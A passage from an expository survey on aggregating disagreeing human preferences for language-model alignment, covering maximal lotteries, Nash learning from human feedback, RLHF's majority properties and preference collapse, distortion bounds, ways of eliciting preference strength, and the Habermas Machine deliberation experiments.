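Another solution is to restrict the preferences that raters can have. Stanford's *Aggregation*, a textbook chapter, lists single-peaked preferences as one such restriction. The options lie on a line, and each rater has a favourite and likes other options less the further they are from it in either direction. With an odd number of raters, the median rater's favourite is then the Condorcet winner. The speed-limit statements run from leaving limits alone to lowering them everywhere, and all five raters have single-peaked preferences over them. The median rater belongs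 to the majority, so A wins. The three options in the cycle don't fit on any line, because each is somebody's last choice and a single-peaked rater never puts the middle option last. Chatbot answers usually differ in length, tone and content at once, so a single line is unlikely to describe them well.

A rule can also return probabilities in place of a ranking.

### Maximal lotteries

A language model may answer the same question thousands of times and doesn't have to give the same answer each time. Conitzer and colleagues suggest that varying the answer may be fairer on controversial questions, since any one answer leaves out considerations that matter to one side.

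A maximal lottery is a way to set the probabilities using only majority margins. Imagine a game in which two players each name an option without seeing the other's choice. The player whose option wins the majority vote receives the margin in points, and the other player loses the same number, which makes the game zero-sum. A maximal lottery is a set of probabilities p for naming the options that never loses on average, whatever the opponent names:

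Σ p(x) · M(x, y) ≥ 0 for every option y

where the sum runs over all options x. At least one such lottery always exists. If there is a Condorcet winner, the only safe strategy is to name it every time, so in the speed-limit example the maximal lottery gives A a probability of 1.

In the cycle, each option has a margin of +1 over the option it beats and −1 against the option it loses to. The condition becomes

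- p(c) − p(b) ≥ 0 when the opponent names a
- p(a) − p(c) ≥ 0 when the opponent names b
- p(b) − p(a) ≥ 0 when the opponent names c

Together these require p(c) ≥ p(b) ≥ p(a) ≥ p(c), so each option gets one third, as each move does in the optimal strategy for rock, paper, scissors.

Maura-Rivero and colleagues argue that developers should train language models to imitate maximal lotteries. One of their reasons is that adding a near-duplicate of one response doesn't change the probabilities of the others. If someone adds a paraphrase of a to the cycle and every rater ranks it next to a, the two versions together still get one third of the probability. They also rely on a 2020 theorem by Florian Brandl and Felix Brandt, who restated Arrow's conditions for choices between lotteries and showed that exactly one rule satisfies independence, unanimity and equal treatment of voters. That rule ranks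 the maximal lottery first. However, the theorem restricts how people can compare lotteries, which is partly why it avoids Arrow's result.

A language model can write an astronomical number of answers, so it's unlikely that one of them beats all the rest. Maura-Rivero and colleagues point out that there is still always a Smith set, the smallest set of answers in which every member beats every answer outside it. For a prompt asking for a summary of the French Revolution, they imagine a set of good summaries that beat all the poor ones. This works if people mostly agree on what a poor summary is. On a divisive question, majority preferences might cycle through nearly every sensible answer, and the Smith set would then exclude few of them.

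### Nash learning from human feedback

Munos, Valko and colleagues (2023), in *Nash Learning from Human Feedback*, apply the same idea to whole language models. They replace the reward model with a preference model, which takes a prompt and two answers and estimates the chance that a randomly chosen person prefers the first. Because it judges pairs, it can represent a cycle. Training then looks for the policy π* (a language model viewed as a set of probabilities over answers) that does best against its strongest opponent:

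π* = argmax over π of min over π′ of P(π ≻ π′)

Here P(π ≻ π′) is the chance that a person prefers an answer from π to an answer from π′. When both players use π*, neither can gain by switching, so this is a Nash equilibrium. No other model can win more than half of its comparisons against π*. Maura-Rivero and colleagues prove that π* is the maximal lottery if raters who are indifferent between two answers choose at random.

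Munos and colleagues argue that the equilibrium reflects a diverse population better than RLHF does. In their example, one type of person prefers answer 2 to answer 1, another prefers 1 to 3, and another prefers 3 to 2. Each type is indifferent between the answers in the other two pairs. If these types make up 30.3%, 34.8% and 34.8% of the population, answer 1 has the highest Borda score, and RLHF without a penalty for drifting from the starting model produces a policy that always gives answer 1. The equilibrium policy gives answers 1 and 2 with probability 34.8% each and answer 3 with probability 30.3%. A small shift in the population could switch the RLHF policy entirely to answer 2 but would barely change the equilibrium.

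The example depends on the cycle, though. With only two answers, the equilibrium policy changes just as abruptly, from never writing an answer to always writing it as that answer's support passes 50%.

The equilibrium for three options can be calculated with a few lines of algebra, but nobody can list all the answers a language model might give, so developers approximate it through self-play. The model writes several answers to a prompt, and each answer's reward is its average chance of beating the others. Reinforcement learning makes the higher-reward answers more likely, which changes what answers compete against in the next round. In the cycle above, a model that mostly writes a would learn to write c, which beats a, then b, which beats c, and then a again. It may never settle, even if its average behaviour over time approaches one third each. In fictitious play, a classical method, each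 new version is trained against the whole mixture of its predecessors. The mixture converges, but storing and running many old versions of a large model takes a lot of storage and compute.

Nash-MD, an algorithm by Munos and colleagues, needs no old versions. The model competes against a blend of its current self and the model it started from, and a penalty of strength τ limits how far it moves from that starting model. They prove that the current version itself converges to the equilibrium of the game with the penalty. After T steps, its KL divergence from that equilibrium (the usual measure of how much two sets of probabilities differ) is at most 8/(τ²(T + 1)). Halving τ brings the equilibrium closer to the true maximal lottery but requires about four times as many steps for the same guarantee. The proof assumes that the algorithm can adjust the probability of every answer separately, which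 isn't true of a neural network.

Munos and colleagues also tested the method on text summarization, with Google's PaLM 2 Large as the judge. The best Nash-MD model beat an RLHF model in 59.8% of comparisons. Plain self-play won 48.9% against the same RLHF model, and a model trained only to beat the starting model won 14.8%. They warn that the comparison with RLHF is not fair, because the two approaches use different learned models of preference and the team did not tune the settings carefully. The test also gives no evidence about what happens when people disagree, because its only judge was a single AI model.

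Maura-Rivero and colleagues tested how RLHF and self-play handle disagreement on a very small problem. They trained Gemma 2 2B, a small language model from Google, to name a favourite colour, using 2,048 simulated comparisons per experiment. With the five-person group described earlier, the RLHF model named red almost every time and the self-play model named blue. When they removed green from the options, the RLHF model switched to blue and the self-play model still named blue. With three people whose preferences formed a cycle, the self-play model named each colour about 33% of the time, and the RLHF model settled on green.

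These results confirm that the algorithms behave as the theory predicts when there are three possible answers. The self-play model received the exact percentages from the simulated data rather than a learned preference model's estimates, and 10% of each training batch was sampled evenly from the three colours to keep the model exploring. It is still unknown how well the method finds an equilibrium among long answers to real prompts.

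### Whether RLHF respects majorities

Critics say RLHF violates two majority principles. Condorcet consistency requires a rule to rank a Condorcet winner first if there is one. Pairwise majority consistency requires that if the majority verdicts on all pairs form a ranking, the rule returns that ranking. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) repeats the claim that RLHF inherits these violations from Borda. In the variant of the speed-limit example where the minority ranks B second, the majority verdicts form the ranking A, B, C, D, but a model fitted to all the labels puts B first, which violates both principles.

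Xiao and colleagues argue that RLHF works well despite failing these basic tests because, in practice, a pair of answers usually gets only one label. That label acts as the majority preference for the pair, so fitting the reward model amounts to applying Copeland's rule, which satisfies both principles. An answer that wins all its comparisons gets the highest score, even if the rest of the data contains cycles.

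The proof assumes exactly one label for every pair of candidate answers and a reward model that can give each answer any score. MultiPref and HelpSteer2 violate the first assumption because most of their pairs have three to five raters. Xiao and colleagues call the agreement between RLHF and majority rule largely incidental, a result of the cost of collecting labels. For pairs with several labels, they recommend taking a majority vote before fitting, which requires many more raters.

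Another difficulty is that the theorem's guarantee covers the verdicts in the dataset, and when each pair has only one label, each "majority" verdict is one person's opinion. Suppose a developer labels each of the six pairs of speed-limit statements by asking one of the five raters, chosen at random. A wins each of its three comparisons 60% of the time, so it wins all three in only 21.6% of such datasets. In 48% of them, no statement beats all the others. RLHF would follow these individual verdicts, which often differ from the majority view of the group.

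The reply is even weaker for a model that generalizes. Raters may disagree about blunt and gentle answers across thousands of prompts, with a different rater labeling each one. A reward model learns one tendency from all of them, so the conflicting labels act somewhat like several votes on the same pair. The averaging that Xiao and colleagues' assumption removed can then occur again.

*Axiom Satisfiability of Linear Rewards in Alignment* shows that a linear reward model can satisfy pairwise majority consistency without ranking the Condorcet winner first. When the majority verdicts contain a cycle, no ranking agrees with all of them, so pairwise majority consistency requires nothing, but a Condorcet winner may still exist. The paper gives one set of constraints on the reward model that guarantees only pairwise majority consistency, and a stricter set that also guarantees that any Condorcet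 winner is ranked first, provided some choice of weights satisfies the stricter set.

### Preference collapse

The majority's order doesn't determine how often the model should write each answer. Suppose 60% of raters prefer answer y to answer z. The Bradley–Terry model fits this with a score gap of log(0.6/0.4), or about 0.41. The formula for the idealized result of training then multiplies the starting odds of writing y by e^(0.41β), which equals 1.5^β. The table gives the share of y after training for two starting models.

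| β (strength of optimization) | y starts at 50% | y starts at 20% |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60% | 27% |
| 5 | 88% | 65% |
| 10 | 98% | 94% |
| 20 | over 99.9% | 99.9% |

At β = 10, a 60% majority in the data becomes near-certainty in the output, even though the reward model represents the 60–40 split correctly. *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF* (2024), an earlier paper by Xiao and other colleagues, calls this preference collapse and treats it as the extreme case of a bias caused by the penalty for moving away from the starting model. Weakening the optimization doesn't solve the problem, because at β = 1 the output matches the raters only if the starting model was evenly split.

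Nash learning has the same tendency. With the same 60–40 split and an even start, the odds of writing y at the penalized equilibrium are e^(0.1/τ), so with a penalty of τ = 0.02 the model writes y 99.3% of the time. Without the penalty, it always writes y, because y is the Condorcet winner. The winning side can also be a minority. *Beyond RLHF and NLHF* (2025) describes groups of almost equal size, each of which has its own favourite and is indifferent among the other answers. If one group is slightly larger than the others, the maximal lottery always chooses its favourite. With ten groups, that answer would be the first choice of little more than a tenth of the population.

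The earlier paper's alternative is preference matching, which replaces the usual penalty with a bonus for spreading probability across answers. The bonus is sized so that each answer's probability is proportional to e^(r(y)). In the two-answer case, the model then writes y 60% of the time. This is better if the raters have different values, but if 40% of them made a mistake, the model gives the wrong answer 40% of the time.

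Exact matching is possible only when the Bradley–Terry model fits the group's choices, and it does not fit them in the speed-limit example. For such cases, Xiao and colleagues propose dividing the raters into subgroups that the model does fit and averaging the subgroups' distributions, weighted by size. They suggest approximating the result by the share of raters who rank each answer first. The language model would then write A 60% of the time, D 40% of the time, and never B or C, the two compromises, although both have higher average ratings than either camp's favourite.

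## Strength of preference

The share of raters who rank an answer first doesn't show how close their second choices came. Neither does a comparison in which a rater only marks the better of two answers. Halpern and colleagues give an example with two answers, where utility is a number for how good an answer is for a particular rater. The first answer has a utility of 2 for every rater. The second has a utility of 3 for half the raters and 1 for the other half. The raters split evenly between the two answers, and the average utility of each is 2. A rule that gives extra weight to the worst-off raters would choose the first answer, since nobody gets less than 2 from it, but the comparisons alone give no basis for choosing either.

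### What one comparison per rater can't reveal

In another population, every rater values both answers at 2. These raters are indifferent and choose at random, so their comparisons also split 50–50. If each rater is anonymous and answers one question, a developer gets the same data from people who don't care as from people in two opposed camps. Adding more raters would only make the estimate of 50% more precise.

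Asking raters the same question twice would help distinguish a divided population from an indifferent one. Under the Bradley–Terry model, a rater with a utility gap of 1 between two answers picks the preferred one 73% of the time. If raters had forgotten their first answer, 61% of the divided population would give the same answer twice, compared with 50% of the indifferent population. With a utility gap of 3, the figure for the divided population would be 91%.

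Comparisons can also hide which answer has the higher average utility. Let utilities run from 0 to 1, and suppose rater i prefers x to y with probability

σ(η · (uᵢ(x) − uᵢ(y)))

where σ is the logistic curve of the Bradley–Terry model and η measures how sharply choices follow utility. (This η describes the raters, whereas the β of earlier sections describes how hard training pushes the language model.) Take η = 5. A fifth of the raters value answer a at 1 and answer b at 0, and the rest value b at 0.1 and a at 0. The minority chooses a 99% of the time. The majority chooses b only 62% of the time, because it barely cares. Overall, a wins 50% of the comparisons, although its average utility is 0.20 and b's is 0.08.

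If we swap the names of the two answers, we get a second population with the same 50–50 split, in which b is the better answer by the same margin. (The match is exact if the minority is 19.9% rather than a fifth.) No method can use the comparisons to distinguish the two populations. The minority's utility gap is ten times the majority's, but it moves the choice only four times as far from 50%, because the logistic curve flattens out. If the curve were a straight line, each rater's choices would shift in proportion to the gap, and we could calculate the average gap from the share of votes. Halpern and colleagues point out that any curve that isn't a straight line allows pairs of populations like these, even with one prompt and two answers.

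Still, noisy choices carry some information about strength of preference. If we rescale the speed-limit ratings so that 1 becomes 0 and 7 becomes 1, each majority rater prefers A to B by one sixth, and each minority rater prefers B to A by one half. If everyone always chose the statement they rated higher, A would win 60% to 40%, as before. With η = 5, majority raters choose A over B only 70% of the time, while minority raters choose B 92% of the time, so B wins 55% to 45%. B also beats C and D, and it has the highest average rating. A wins the vote again once η exceeds about 9.4. Choices carry less information about strength when raters more reliably choose the answer they like better.

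### Distortion

Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, calculate how much average utility a training method can lose in this way. They define the distortion of a method f as

dist(f) = sup over D of [ max over x of AvgUtil(x) ] / AvgUtil(f)

Here D is a population of raters, AvgUtil(x) is that population's average utility for answer x, and AvgUtil(f) is its average utility for the answers that f produces after seeing an unlimited number of comparisons. The supremum (sup) means that distortion is measured on the worst population. A distortion of 1 is perfect, and a distortion of 3 means that the raters may get only a third of the average utility possible.

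The analysis assumes that every rater's utilities lie between 0 and 1, that all raters follow the response curve above with the same η, and that the raters are a random sample of the population. It treats each prompt separately and lets the model learn any set of probabilities over a finite list of answers. Taking averages also assumes that utilities are comparable between people.

Some distortion is unavoidable. To see why, extend the earlier example from two answers to a hundred. The minority values one special answer at 1 and everything else at 0, and the majority values the special answer at 0 and all the others at 0.1. Every pair now splits 50–50, so a method that sees one comparison per rater can only guess which answer is special. Its guesses deliver an average utility of about 0.08, when 0.20 was available. With more answers and a majority that cares even less, the ratio approaches

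(η/2) · (1 + e^(−η)) / (1 − e^(−η))

which is close to η/2 unless η is small. Gölz and colleagues prove that no method can guarantee a lower distortion than this from one comparison per rater.

Nash learning, which trains a model that no other model beats in a majority of comparisons, achieves exactly this bound. The proof replaces the logistic curve with straight lines. The curve is steepest at zero, where its slope is L = 1/4, and its average slope between 0 and η is ℓ = (σ(η) − 1/2)/η. For any two answers x and y, the share of raters who prefer x then satisfies

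P(x ≻ y) − 1/2 ≤ η · (L · AvgUtil(x) − ℓ · AvgUtil(y))

The Nash policy wins at least half its comparisons against every opponent, including the answer with the highest average utility. With the Nash policy as x and that answer as y, the left side is therefore at least zero. So the Nash policy's average utility is at least ℓ/L times the best available, which gives the bound of L/ℓ above.

RLHF amounts to Borda's rule here, and the proof for it has to use the straight-line step twice, so the upper bound is the square of the Nash bound. Gölz and colleagues also prove that RLHF's worst case is at least about η when η is large, so the true worst case lies between about η and an amount of order η².

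| η | Chance of choosing the better of two answers 0.1 apart | Distortion of Nash learning (best possible) | Upper bound for RLHF |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 52% | 1.08 | 1.17 |
| 5 | 62% | 2.53 | 6.42 |
| 10 | 73% | 5.00 | 25.0 |
| 20 | 88% | 10.0 | 100 |

Public leaderboards that fit one Bradley–Terry model to users' votes have the same weakness. Gölz and colleagues point out that the top-ranked model could be about η times less useful to the average user than a lower-ranked one.

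Gölz and colleagues show that the lower bound still holds when each rater answers several questions, even though a rule might then use patterns within individual raters' choices to find the special answer. Their result applies to any rule that, with m answers, has at most a 1/m probability of picking a Condorcet loser, an answer that loses every two-way majority vote. To do better in the worst case, a developer would have to be willing to choose an answer that loses to every alternative because a few people care about it a great deal. Many people would consider that a failure of the rule, even if it raises the average.

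The worst-case population is also unusual because most of its members get almost no utility from any answer, so actual losses may be much smaller. In *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment*, Brodkey, Tamez and Roth (2026) took people's ratings of four coffees, simulated one comparison per person, and used held-out ratings to measure how much utility each method delivered. With Nash learning, the distortion in the worst-served group averaged 1.28. But with only four coffees, the test couldn't reproduce the constructions that need many answers.

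Brodkey and colleagues focus on those groups because Nash learning's guarantee covers only the average of the whole population, so it can still serve some members badly. Their method gives different users different answers, based on what the system knows about their group memberships. Its worst-case guarantee equals that of Nash learning, but holds for every listed group at once, including groups that overlap. On the coffee data, it reduced the worst group's average distortion to 1.08. If nearly everyone in a group has the same favourite answer, and the model is free to give it, that group's distortion approaches 1. The method doesn't help when the model must give everyone the same answer, or when group membership is unrelated to what people want.

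### When the model must stay close to its starting point

The results so far leave out the usual limit on how far training may move the language model from its starting point, the reference model. Gölz and colleagues prove that Nash learning keeps its bound under such a limit when compared with the best model the limit allows. RLHF's worst case becomes much worse under the limit and grows exponentially with η.

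Their proof uses three answers, a, b and c. In a version with η = 10, nearly all raters value c at 1, a at 0.1 and b at 0. One rater in 5,000 values b at 1 and both a and c at 0. Half the time the reference model writes a, and half the time b. It almost never writes c, and the limit prevents it from learning to. That leaves a choice between a and b, and a has 500 times the average utility of b.

Suppose c appears in the comparison data about 22,000 times as often as a or b. Almost everything the reward model learns about a and b then comes from comparisons with c, which both nearly always lose. Answer a wins 0.022% of these comparisons, and b wins 0.025% because a few raters like it very much. Raters who compare a with b directly choose a 73% of the time, but these comparisons are too rare to change which answer scores higher. The reward model therefore scores b above a, and the trained language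 model writes b almost every time. If the two answers in a pair are not drawn independently, the distortion can exceed any limit that depends only on η.

Oko, Ulichney and colleagues, in *Distortion of AI Alignment Revisited*, reply that the exponential growth comes from a mismatch between the answers that raters compare and the answers that the reference model produces. They study a version of RLHF that caps the learned scores. In what they call a representative regime, its distortion grows in proportion to η · B, ignoring logarithmic factors, where B bounds the logarithm of the ratio between an answer's probability in the comparison data and its probability under the reference model. In the example above, a and b each make up half of the reference model's output but only about one in 22,000 answers in the data, so B is at least 9. When the two distributions match, the distortion is of order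 η, which is the best possible up to a constant factor.

The two papers, which share an author, Nika Haghtalab, don't contradict each other. Gölz and colleagues allowed any mismatch and left open the case without one, for which they knew only that the distortion of RLHF is at least about η. Nash learning's worst-case distortion is about η/2, so when η is large it is lower than that of standard RLHF by a factor of at least about two. The papers differ on what to expect in practice. The lay summary of *Distortion of AI Alignment Revisited* concludes that diverse preferences alone don't usually make RLHF break down. That conclusion is fair for a developer who collects comparisons on the reference model's own answers, but less reassuring for one who reuses comparisons of answers written by other models, where the mismatch might be large and is seldom measured.

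### Asking raters for more

Researchers have proposed several ways to get information about how strongly raters prefer an answer without asking them for a number. One is to ask each rater a second question. In *Linear Social Choice with Few Queries*, Ge, Halpern and colleagues (2026) work out what the second question adds when a rater's utility for an answer is a weighted sum of the answer's features. Their main analysis assumes that raters always choose the answer with the higher utility and that the developer can ask about any combination of differences in features.

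Under these conditions, one comparison per rater is enough to find the answer with the highest average utility. For each comparison, one can subtract the rejected answer's features from the chosen answer's, then average these differences over questions drawn evenly from all directions. For any single rater, the average points in the direction of that rater's weights, because the components at right angles to them cancel out. Its length is the same for every rater, so the average over the whole population is proportional to the raters' average weights. If 60% of raters care only about brevity and 40% only about accuracy, the estimated weights on brevity and accuracy are in the ratio 3 to 2.

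This is compatible with the earlier finding that comparisons don't reveal average utility, because Ge and colleagues give every rater's list of weights a length of one, and so assume that everyone cares equally strongly overall. A rater who hardly cares about one pair of answers must then care more about another, and comparisons of other pairs reveal which. The assumption rules out people who care little about everything, like the majority in the worst-case example. It also settles in advance how strongly one person's preferences count against another's, which was much of the original difficulty.

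Even with this assumption, one comparison per rater doesn't show how unequally an answer treats people. If half the raters want long answers and half want short ones, equally strongly, every comparison splits 50–50, whatever the two answers contain. The same would happen if the raters were divided over formal and casual language instead. A developer who wants an answer that divides people as little as possible needs to know whether the raters disagree about length or formality.

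A second question to the same rater can show whether length divides the raters. If it does, those who chose the longer answer once will tend to choose the longer one again. Ge and colleagues prove that two comparisons per rater identify the full distribution of raters' weights, given enough raters. A developer could then optimize for any measure of group welfare, including those that give priority to the worst-off. Halpern and colleagues report that Chidambaram and colleagues found the same limit on single comparisons when raters choose with Bradley–Terry noise.

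Letting raters answer "about equal" can achieve as much with a single question. In the example at the start of this section, indifferent raters would all give that answer, and raters with a gap of 1 would not, as long as the gap is large enough for them to notice. Ge and colleagues analyse a graded question of this kind, which records whether a rater's preference exceeds some threshold. They prove that asking each rater one such question identifies the full distribution for almost any threshold. The proof requires the threshold to be the same for everyone, and the developer has to control both the size and direction of the difference between two answers. Some datasets, such as MultiPref, already include graded answers, but the proof doesn't establish that real raters use such labels consistently enough.

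Another option is to show raters three answers and ask for the best. Suppose raters' utilities for x, y and z vary independently around the same average. Then every pair splits 50–50, and each answer is the best of the three for a third of the raters. If x and y are instead near-copies that appeal to the same people, every pair still splits 50–50, but z is now best for half the raters and x and y for a quarter each. *Learning Correlated Reward Models* (2025), by Cherapanamjeri and colleagues, generalizes this example. It proves that if utilities follow a multivariate normal distribution (the bell curve extended to several answers), best-of-three choices identify the averages and the correlations, while pairwise choices don't. The model is a poor fit for raters in two opposed camps, because a bell curve has a single peak.

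*What Does Disagreement Mean?* (2026) describes a similar result from 2025, in which ternary or ranking-based responses recover hidden differences between raters that binary comparisons miss. It warns that such methods assume the disagreement comes from stable differences between people. To check this, it proposes asking the same rater the same question more than once and allowing raters to abstain.

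Response times can show how strong a preference is without asking raters extra questions. *Response Time Enhances Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (Echenique, Fallah and colleagues, 2026) uses the drift-diffusion model, a standard account of quick decisions in psychology. In this model, a rater's leaning starts at zero and moves at random, with a steady drift towards the answer the rater prefers. The drift v is the first answer's utility minus the second's. The rater chooses the first answer if the leaning reaches b before −b, and the second otherwise. If we ignore the time taken, the chance of choosing the first answer is σ(2bv), as in the Bradley–Terry model. But a larger difference in utility also makes the decision faster on average, so the time taken gives information about the strength of the preference.

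Echenique and colleagues find a weight w(t) for each response time t such that a rater's choice, coded as +1 or −1 and multiplied by w(t), equals on average v, the rater's difference in utility. Averaging over all raters therefore gives the average difference in utility, even if raters are anonymous and each makes only one choice. With b = 1, an indifferent rater takes one of the model's time units on average. A choice made at time 0.1 then gets a weight of 9, one at 0.5 a weight of about 1, and one at 2 a weight close to 0. The method also estimates b from the data, assuming that all raters share the same b.

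The team tested the method on synthetic data and on an existing dataset of people's choices between payments at different times. It did as well on both as a version that was given the true value of b, while the estimate from choices alone remained biased even with more data. The payment data came from real people, but their task was far simpler than judging a chatbot's answers. Someone comparing two long answers spends most of the time reading, and a careless rater who clicks at once looks like one with a strong preference. The paper discusses adjustments for the time spent processing the options and for raters with different values of b.

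*ResponseRank* (2025) also learns preference strength from response times, and compares a version that groups the comparisons into strata with one that pools them all. Its experiments on synthetic comparisons use simulated response times, and its language-modelling experiments use real annotators' times from MultiPref. Echenique and colleagues urge developers to record response times in future datasets, which costs almost nothing.

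## Training a language model to write statements a group accepts

Raters can also explain their views in writing. This takes longer than clicking on an answer, but it provides information about the rater as well as the answers. Bakker and colleagues asked small groups to write down their opinions on a political question. They used a language model to draft statements, based on these opinions, that the whole group might accept, and trained a reward model to predict how much each person would agree with each draft.

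This changes where the aggregation happens. Fitting a standard reward model already settles the disagreements between raters. The reward model here takes in a question, a statement s and the opinion oᵢ that person i wrote, and it assumes that

P(i prefers s to s′) = σ(r(s, oᵢ) − r(s′, oᵢ))

This is still the Bradley–Terry formula, but the same pair of statements can now get opposite scores for two people with opposed opinions. Combining the scores is a separate step, and the developer has to choose a rule for it.

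### Drafting, predicting and selecting

The team wrote 152 questions by hand, mostly of the form "Should the government...?", and prompted Chinchilla, a DeepMind language model with 70 billion parameters, to produce more like them. After removing questions likely to attract extremist or discriminatory answers, they had 2,922. They grouped these into 110 topics and kept some topics out of training to test the system on unfamiliar subjects. Training and evaluation involved 3,211 people in the United Kingdom, in 746 groups of four or five.

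Training went through the same three steps twice:

1. Each person wrote an opinion, and the language model drafted statements from the group's opinions. For some drafts the team silently left out one or two people's opinions. Everyone rated six statements on two 7-point scales, one for agreement and one for quality.
2. The team fine-tuned the language model on statements with an average quality rating of at least 6. They ignored the agreement ratings here, because they wanted the model to keep drafting a range of positions.
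3. They trained the reward model on each person's ratings, after turning the six ratings into up to 15 comparisons.

The finished system drafts 16 statements, uses a reward model to predict how much each person will agree with each one, and returns the draft with the highest average predicted agreement. The reward model only picks among the drafts and isn't used to train the language model to write statements people agree with. A developer can therefore change the rule for combining scores without retraining anything, although changing it made no reliable difference to people's ratings in the team's test.

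One output, which the team picked at random from those on divisive questions, is about the speed limits in the shared example. One person thought the higher limits were fine but wanted some of the lower ones, such as 30 miles per hour in built-up areas, reduced and better enforced. Another wanted lower limits to cut pollution, save fuel and prevent deaths. The third thought the limits were mainly fine and liked the reductions around schools. The system wrote that the current limits are appropriate, that enforcement should be stricter in places such as school areas, and that people should be taught how fast driving affects fuel use and pollution. This is close to statement B in the table. It includes the second person's reasons but not the lower limits they wanted. Two of the three wanted some limits reduced, so statement C, which lowers limits only in towns, might have suited this group at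 least as well.

### How participants rated the statements

In the main evaluation, 530 people in groups of five rated statements from the full system and three simpler ones. Two of the simpler systems were plain Chinchilla models, one prompted with three examples of good consensus statements and the other with none. The third was the fine-tuned model without the selection step, so it returned the only draft it wrote. Bakker and colleagues compared systems in pairs by the average agreement each group gave their statements. The full system beat each prompted model more than 70% of the time, and it also did better when they compared the ratings of each group's least satisfied member. Another 267 people rated statements on unfamiliar topics, with similar results.

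Fine-tuning raised agreement more than selecting statements by predicted agreement did. In a regression on the log-odds scale, fine-tuning raised agreement by 0.40 over the model prompted with examples, and adding the selection step raised it by a further 0.12. About three quarters of the combined gain therefore came from fine-tuning, which used only quality ratings. People may agree more readily with a well-written statement. Bakker and colleagues acknowledge that they don't know exactly why participants preferred their system's statements, and that raters may use quality as a proxy for agreement.

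In groups of four, each person rated three of the system's statements and the opinions of the other three members. Excluding ties, people rated their favourite statement from the system above their favourite opinion 65% of the time. On unfamiliar topics the figure fell to 59.5%, with a confidence interval of 56% to 63%. But the members were stating their own views and hadn't tried to write anything the group could accept, so these figures are weak evidence of how well a person would do at the same task.

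An absolute measure is more informative. When a group had split over a plain statement of one side, 65.6% of the system's statements were less divisive. In 40.8% of these rounds, at least one of its statements had unanimous support, meaning that everyone at least somewhat agreed with it. In the speed-limit table, only C meets this standard, because B leaves the two minority raters neutral. In about three fifths of the divided rounds, no statement from the system got even "somewhat agree" from all four or five people. The team suspects that its participants, who all came from one crowdsourcing platform in one country, were also more alike than the public.

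### Leaving people out

A system could win these comparisons with bland statements that almost anybody would accept, whatever the group had written. This could be checked because some statements in the main evaluation silently omitted one or two of the five opinions, but all five people rated those statements. If the opinions made no difference, the people whose opinions were omitted should have agreed with the statements as much as the others did.

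They agreed less, by an average of 0.47 points on the 7-point scale (95% confidence interval 0.21 to 0.73). Their quality ratings were only 0.10 points lower, which is within the margin of error, and the difference between the two drops was statistically significant. The drafts therefore followed the particular opinions in the prompt.

Leaving out a person's opinion lowered that person's agreement with the statement by about half a point, but they rated the quality of its writing about as highly as everyone else did. An organiser using such a system who checked only the quality ratings would probably not notice that someone's opinion was missing.

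### From predicted scores to a simulated election

*AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation* (Tessler, Bakker and colleagues, *Science*, 2024) extended this work with a system called the Habermas Machine. It is named after the German philosopher Jürgen Habermas, who proposed that people who deliberate rationally under ideal conditions will come to agree. Training and testing the system involved 5,734 people in the United Kingdom.

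The drafting model was again a fine-tuned Chinchilla with 70 billion parameters, and the reward model was a smaller version with 1.4 billion. The main change was in how the system combines predictions. It uses the predicted scores only to predict how each person would rank the 16 drafts, then holds an election with these rankings as ballots. Several of the same researchers give two reasons for this change in *Can AI Mediation Improve Democratic Deliberation?* (Tessler, Evans and colleagues, 2026). Averaging scores assumes that one person's strength of feeling is comparable with another's, which the researchers consider questionable, and it may reward people who exaggerate how much they like or dislike an option. However, an election based on rankings doesn't account for how strongly people feel.

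The election uses Markus Schulze's rule, which picks the Condorcet winner if there is one. Otherwise, the rule compares chains of victories in the two-way majority votes. A chain from x to y is a sequence of options, starting with x and ending with y, in which each option beats the next. The chain is as strong as its narrowest victory. Option x ranks above y if the strongest chain from x to y is stronger than the strongest chain from y to x. The winner is the option that no other option ranks above.

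Suppose nine people rank three drafts. Four rank them a, b, c, three rank them b, c, a, and two rank them c, a, b. Then a beats b by 6 votes to 3, b beats c by 7 to 2, and c beats a by 5 to 4.

| Pair | Strongest chain one way | Strongest chain the other way | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| a and b | a to b: 6 | b to c to a: 5 | a above b |
| a and c | a to b to c: 6 | c to a: 5 | a above c |
| b and c | b to c: 7 | c to a to b: 5 | b above c |

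Draft a wins, and the rule in effect overrides the narrowest of the three majorities. A maximal lottery on the same votes would pick draft a 56% of the time, draft c 33% and draft b 11%. In a symmetrical cycle, such as the earlier one among three raters, all the chains are equally strong, so the rule needs a tie-break.

Tessler and colleagues chose this rule because it is independent of clones, so near-copies among the sixteen drafts shouldn't change which idea wins. Chooi, Gölz and colleagues (2026) point out in *Finding Common Ground in a Sea of Alternatives* that this protection covers only drafts that every voter ranks next to each other. If even one voter ranks another draft between two paraphrases, the paraphrases can still affect the result.

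In the speed-limit example, the Schulze rule therefore selects A, the Condorcet winner, which the minority rates 1. Chooi and colleagues object to the rule as "inherently majoritarian" for similar reasons. Whether the Habermas Machine would return such a statement depends on its drafts. If the drafting model writes only compromises like B and C, the rule can't select A. The minority's influence therefore depends heavily on the drafting model, which offers no formal guarantee.

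### The deliberation, and a comparison with human mediators

A session lasted about an hour and usually covered three questions. Participants, in groups of about five, spent five minutes privately writing an opinion. They then rated and ranked a few statements from the machine, each of which had won its own simulated election. Another Schulze election, with the participants' real rankings as ballots, chose one of these statements for the group. Everyone wrote a private critique of it, the machine drafted revised statements from the opinions and critiques, and the group ranked the new statements. At the end, each person chose between the winning initial statement and the winning revised one. Participants knew that an algorithm had written the statements, and they never talked to one another.

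To compare the machine with human mediators, Tessler and colleagues recruited 75 groups of six and randomly chose one member of each as the mediator. The mediators were trained and could earn a bonus of up to roughly half their base pay for writing statements the group preferred. In each round, the other members compared one statement by the mediator with one by the machine, and there was no critique stage.

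Participants preferred the machine's statement 56% of the time. The machine's statements had 1.36 times the odds of a higher endorsement rating and 1.54 times the odds of a higher quality rating. They were also longer, averaging 126 words against 105, and length affected people's ratings, but they were still endorsed more after the team controlled for length.

The machine's lead over the mediators is reliable but small, and the mediators were briefly trained amateurs, so a professional might well have done better than the machine. Tessler and colleagues put more weight on speed, since the machine took seconds to write a statement and the mediators took several minutes.

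The team also asked 155 outsiders to judge the statements. They found the machine's statements clearer, more informative, less illogical, better at capturing the majority's view and less likely to express the writer's own opinion. They saw no reliable difference in whether the statements summarized the opinions fairly or included the minority's view. The article's abstract lists perceived fairness among the machine's advantages, but the outsiders' answers to the direct question about fairness don't support that.

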